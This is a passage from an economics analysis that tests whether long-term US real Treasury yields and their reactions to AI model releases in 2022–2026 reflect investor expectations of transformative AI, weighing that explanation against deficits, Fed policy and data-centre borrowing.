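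Björkegren suggests that investors may care about who will collect the gains. A closed model concentrates profits in the company that owns it, while an open one spreads them across many firms and may lead those firms to borrow for computing equipment. That explanation would fit theories in which the savings of rich capital owners push yields down. The pattern could also be due to chance in a small sample, in which case the pooled result would be the better guide. A total effect near zero is more consistent with the movement of yields since 2022 than a fall of three points.

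### What each explanation predicts

The table sets out what five explanations predict for long-term real yields. More than one of them can be true at once.

| Explanation | Level of yields | Reaction to a strong new model | Where yields move most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most investors expect transformative AI, which raises yields | Several points above normal | Clear rise | Long maturities, unless they expect it very soon |
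| Only a constrained minority expects it | A few basis points above what the majority thinks right | Rise of about one basis point | Probably the bonds that believers short |
| Most investors expect large gains from AI, which lower yields | Lower than without AI | Fall | Depends on the theory |
| Companies are borrowing to build data centres | Somewhat higher | Rise, if the model encourages more building | The years of the building boom |
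| Deficits, inflation and the Federal Reserve | Higher | None | Long maturities for deficits, shorter ones for the Fed |

The level of yields is strong evidence against the first explanation for anyone who accepts the Ramsey rule. The 30-year real yield was 3.3% in December 2026, about 1.7 points higher than at the end of 2022, whereas Cotra's timelines implied 5.9% in Chow and colleagues' model. Several causes other than AI had helped to raise the yield. Even if AI had caused the whole rise, the model would imply a chance of a little under 30% that transformative AI arrives by 2043.

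The evidence can't rule out the second explanation, mainly because the effect it predicts is so small. Suppose believers have 2% of the influence on the yield, and after the release of a strong new model they think the yield should be half a percentage point higher than they had thought before. The market yield then rises by one basis point. A yield that typically moves by a percentage point a year moves by about 35 basis points over 31 trading days, so an average over 30 releases still has random noise of around 6 basis points. Detecting the believers' effect would take roughly 5,000 releases.

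The minority of investors who expect transformative AI can't have caused the ten-basis-point fall in yields that Andrews and Farboodi found. Those who trust the Ramsey rule would have been selling bonds, which raises yields. If others thought AI would lower yields, they would have had to buy between $160 billion and $640 billion of long-term bonds within weeks to cause the fall, by the same rough rule. Unless the fall was a coincidence, investors with far more money must have changed their minds.

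Andrews and Farboodi found no unusual trading volume in Treasuries around the releases. This is what we would expect from Halperin's argument that prices can change without trading, provided that most investors read the news in the same way. But it is weak support, because about $1.2 trillion of Treasuries trade each day, so even $640 billion of extra purchases over a month would have raised volume by only 2% or 3%.

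A Treasury auction gives more direct evidence that believers who sold bonds in 2026 would have found willing buyers. On 7 October the Treasury offered $39 billion of ten-year notes and received $108 billion of bids, and the notes sold at a yield of 5.30% (Richter 2026, *Thoughts on the 10-Year Treasury Auction's 5.30% Yield, Highest since 2000*). The banks that have to buy whatever other investors don't want took 2.5% of the notes, their lowest share on record, according to The Daily Upside's *Brisk $39 Billion Treasury Auction Offers Bond Market Breather*. The investors who bought the rest thought 5.30% was a good return for ten years, which someone who expects explosive growth or extinction would be unlikely to think.

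Yields can also differ from a majority forecast. In a May 2026 Bank of America survey that Dolan cites, more than 60% of asset managers expected the 30-year nominal yield to pass 6% within a year. If they had all been free to trade on this forecast and confident enough in it, their selling should have moved the yield most of the way there at once. Instead, the yield reached 5.69% around the start of October and was back at 5.42% by early December. However, such a survey counts each manager's answer equally, regardless of how much money they manage, and managers who expect the yield to pass 6% at some point may not expect it to stay there.

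Between November 2025 and November 2026, the ten-year real yield rose by about 1.06 percentage points and the 30-year real yield by about 0.75. This implies that the rate for the last 20 of the 30 years rose by only 0.6 points, from about 2.8% to 3.4%. A growing belief in transformative AI in the late 2030s or 2040s should have raised this later rate more than the ten-year rate. Tighter monetary policy and a building boom should raise the ten-year rate more, as happened here.

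A belief that AI will arrive soon could also produce this pattern. If investors came to see a 10% chance of extinction, spread evenly over the next ten years, and no risk after that, the ten-year yield would rise by about 1.05 points and the rate for later years wouldn't change. Expected rate increases by the Fed are a much simpler explanation, and hardly anyone in the bond market talks about yields in terms of extinction risk, but the shape of the yield curve alone can't rule out the AI explanation.

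Events in November 2026 rule out expectations of transformative AI as the cause of that month's rise in real yields. A greater risk of extinction would raise nominal and real yields together, but the nominal 30-year yield was almost the same on 23 November as at the end of October. Ten-year real yields were higher mainly because expected inflation had fallen. Faster expected growth could raise real yields and lower inflation at the same time, but investors were selling AI shares that month. On 25 November, with Nasdaq 100 futures down about 3% before trading opened, the ten-year nominal yield fell by as much as ten basis points, according to *US-Anleihen*. A portfolio manager quoted there attributed the fall to cheaper oil and demand for safe assets.

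Yields therefore fell when investors lost confidence in AI companies, but they had also tended to fall when those companies released strong models. A simple measure of optimism about AI would have fallen in the first case and risen in the second. However, the releases had no clear effect on Nvidia's share price or the S&P 500 in Andrews and Farboodi's data, so they were probably news about something other than profits.
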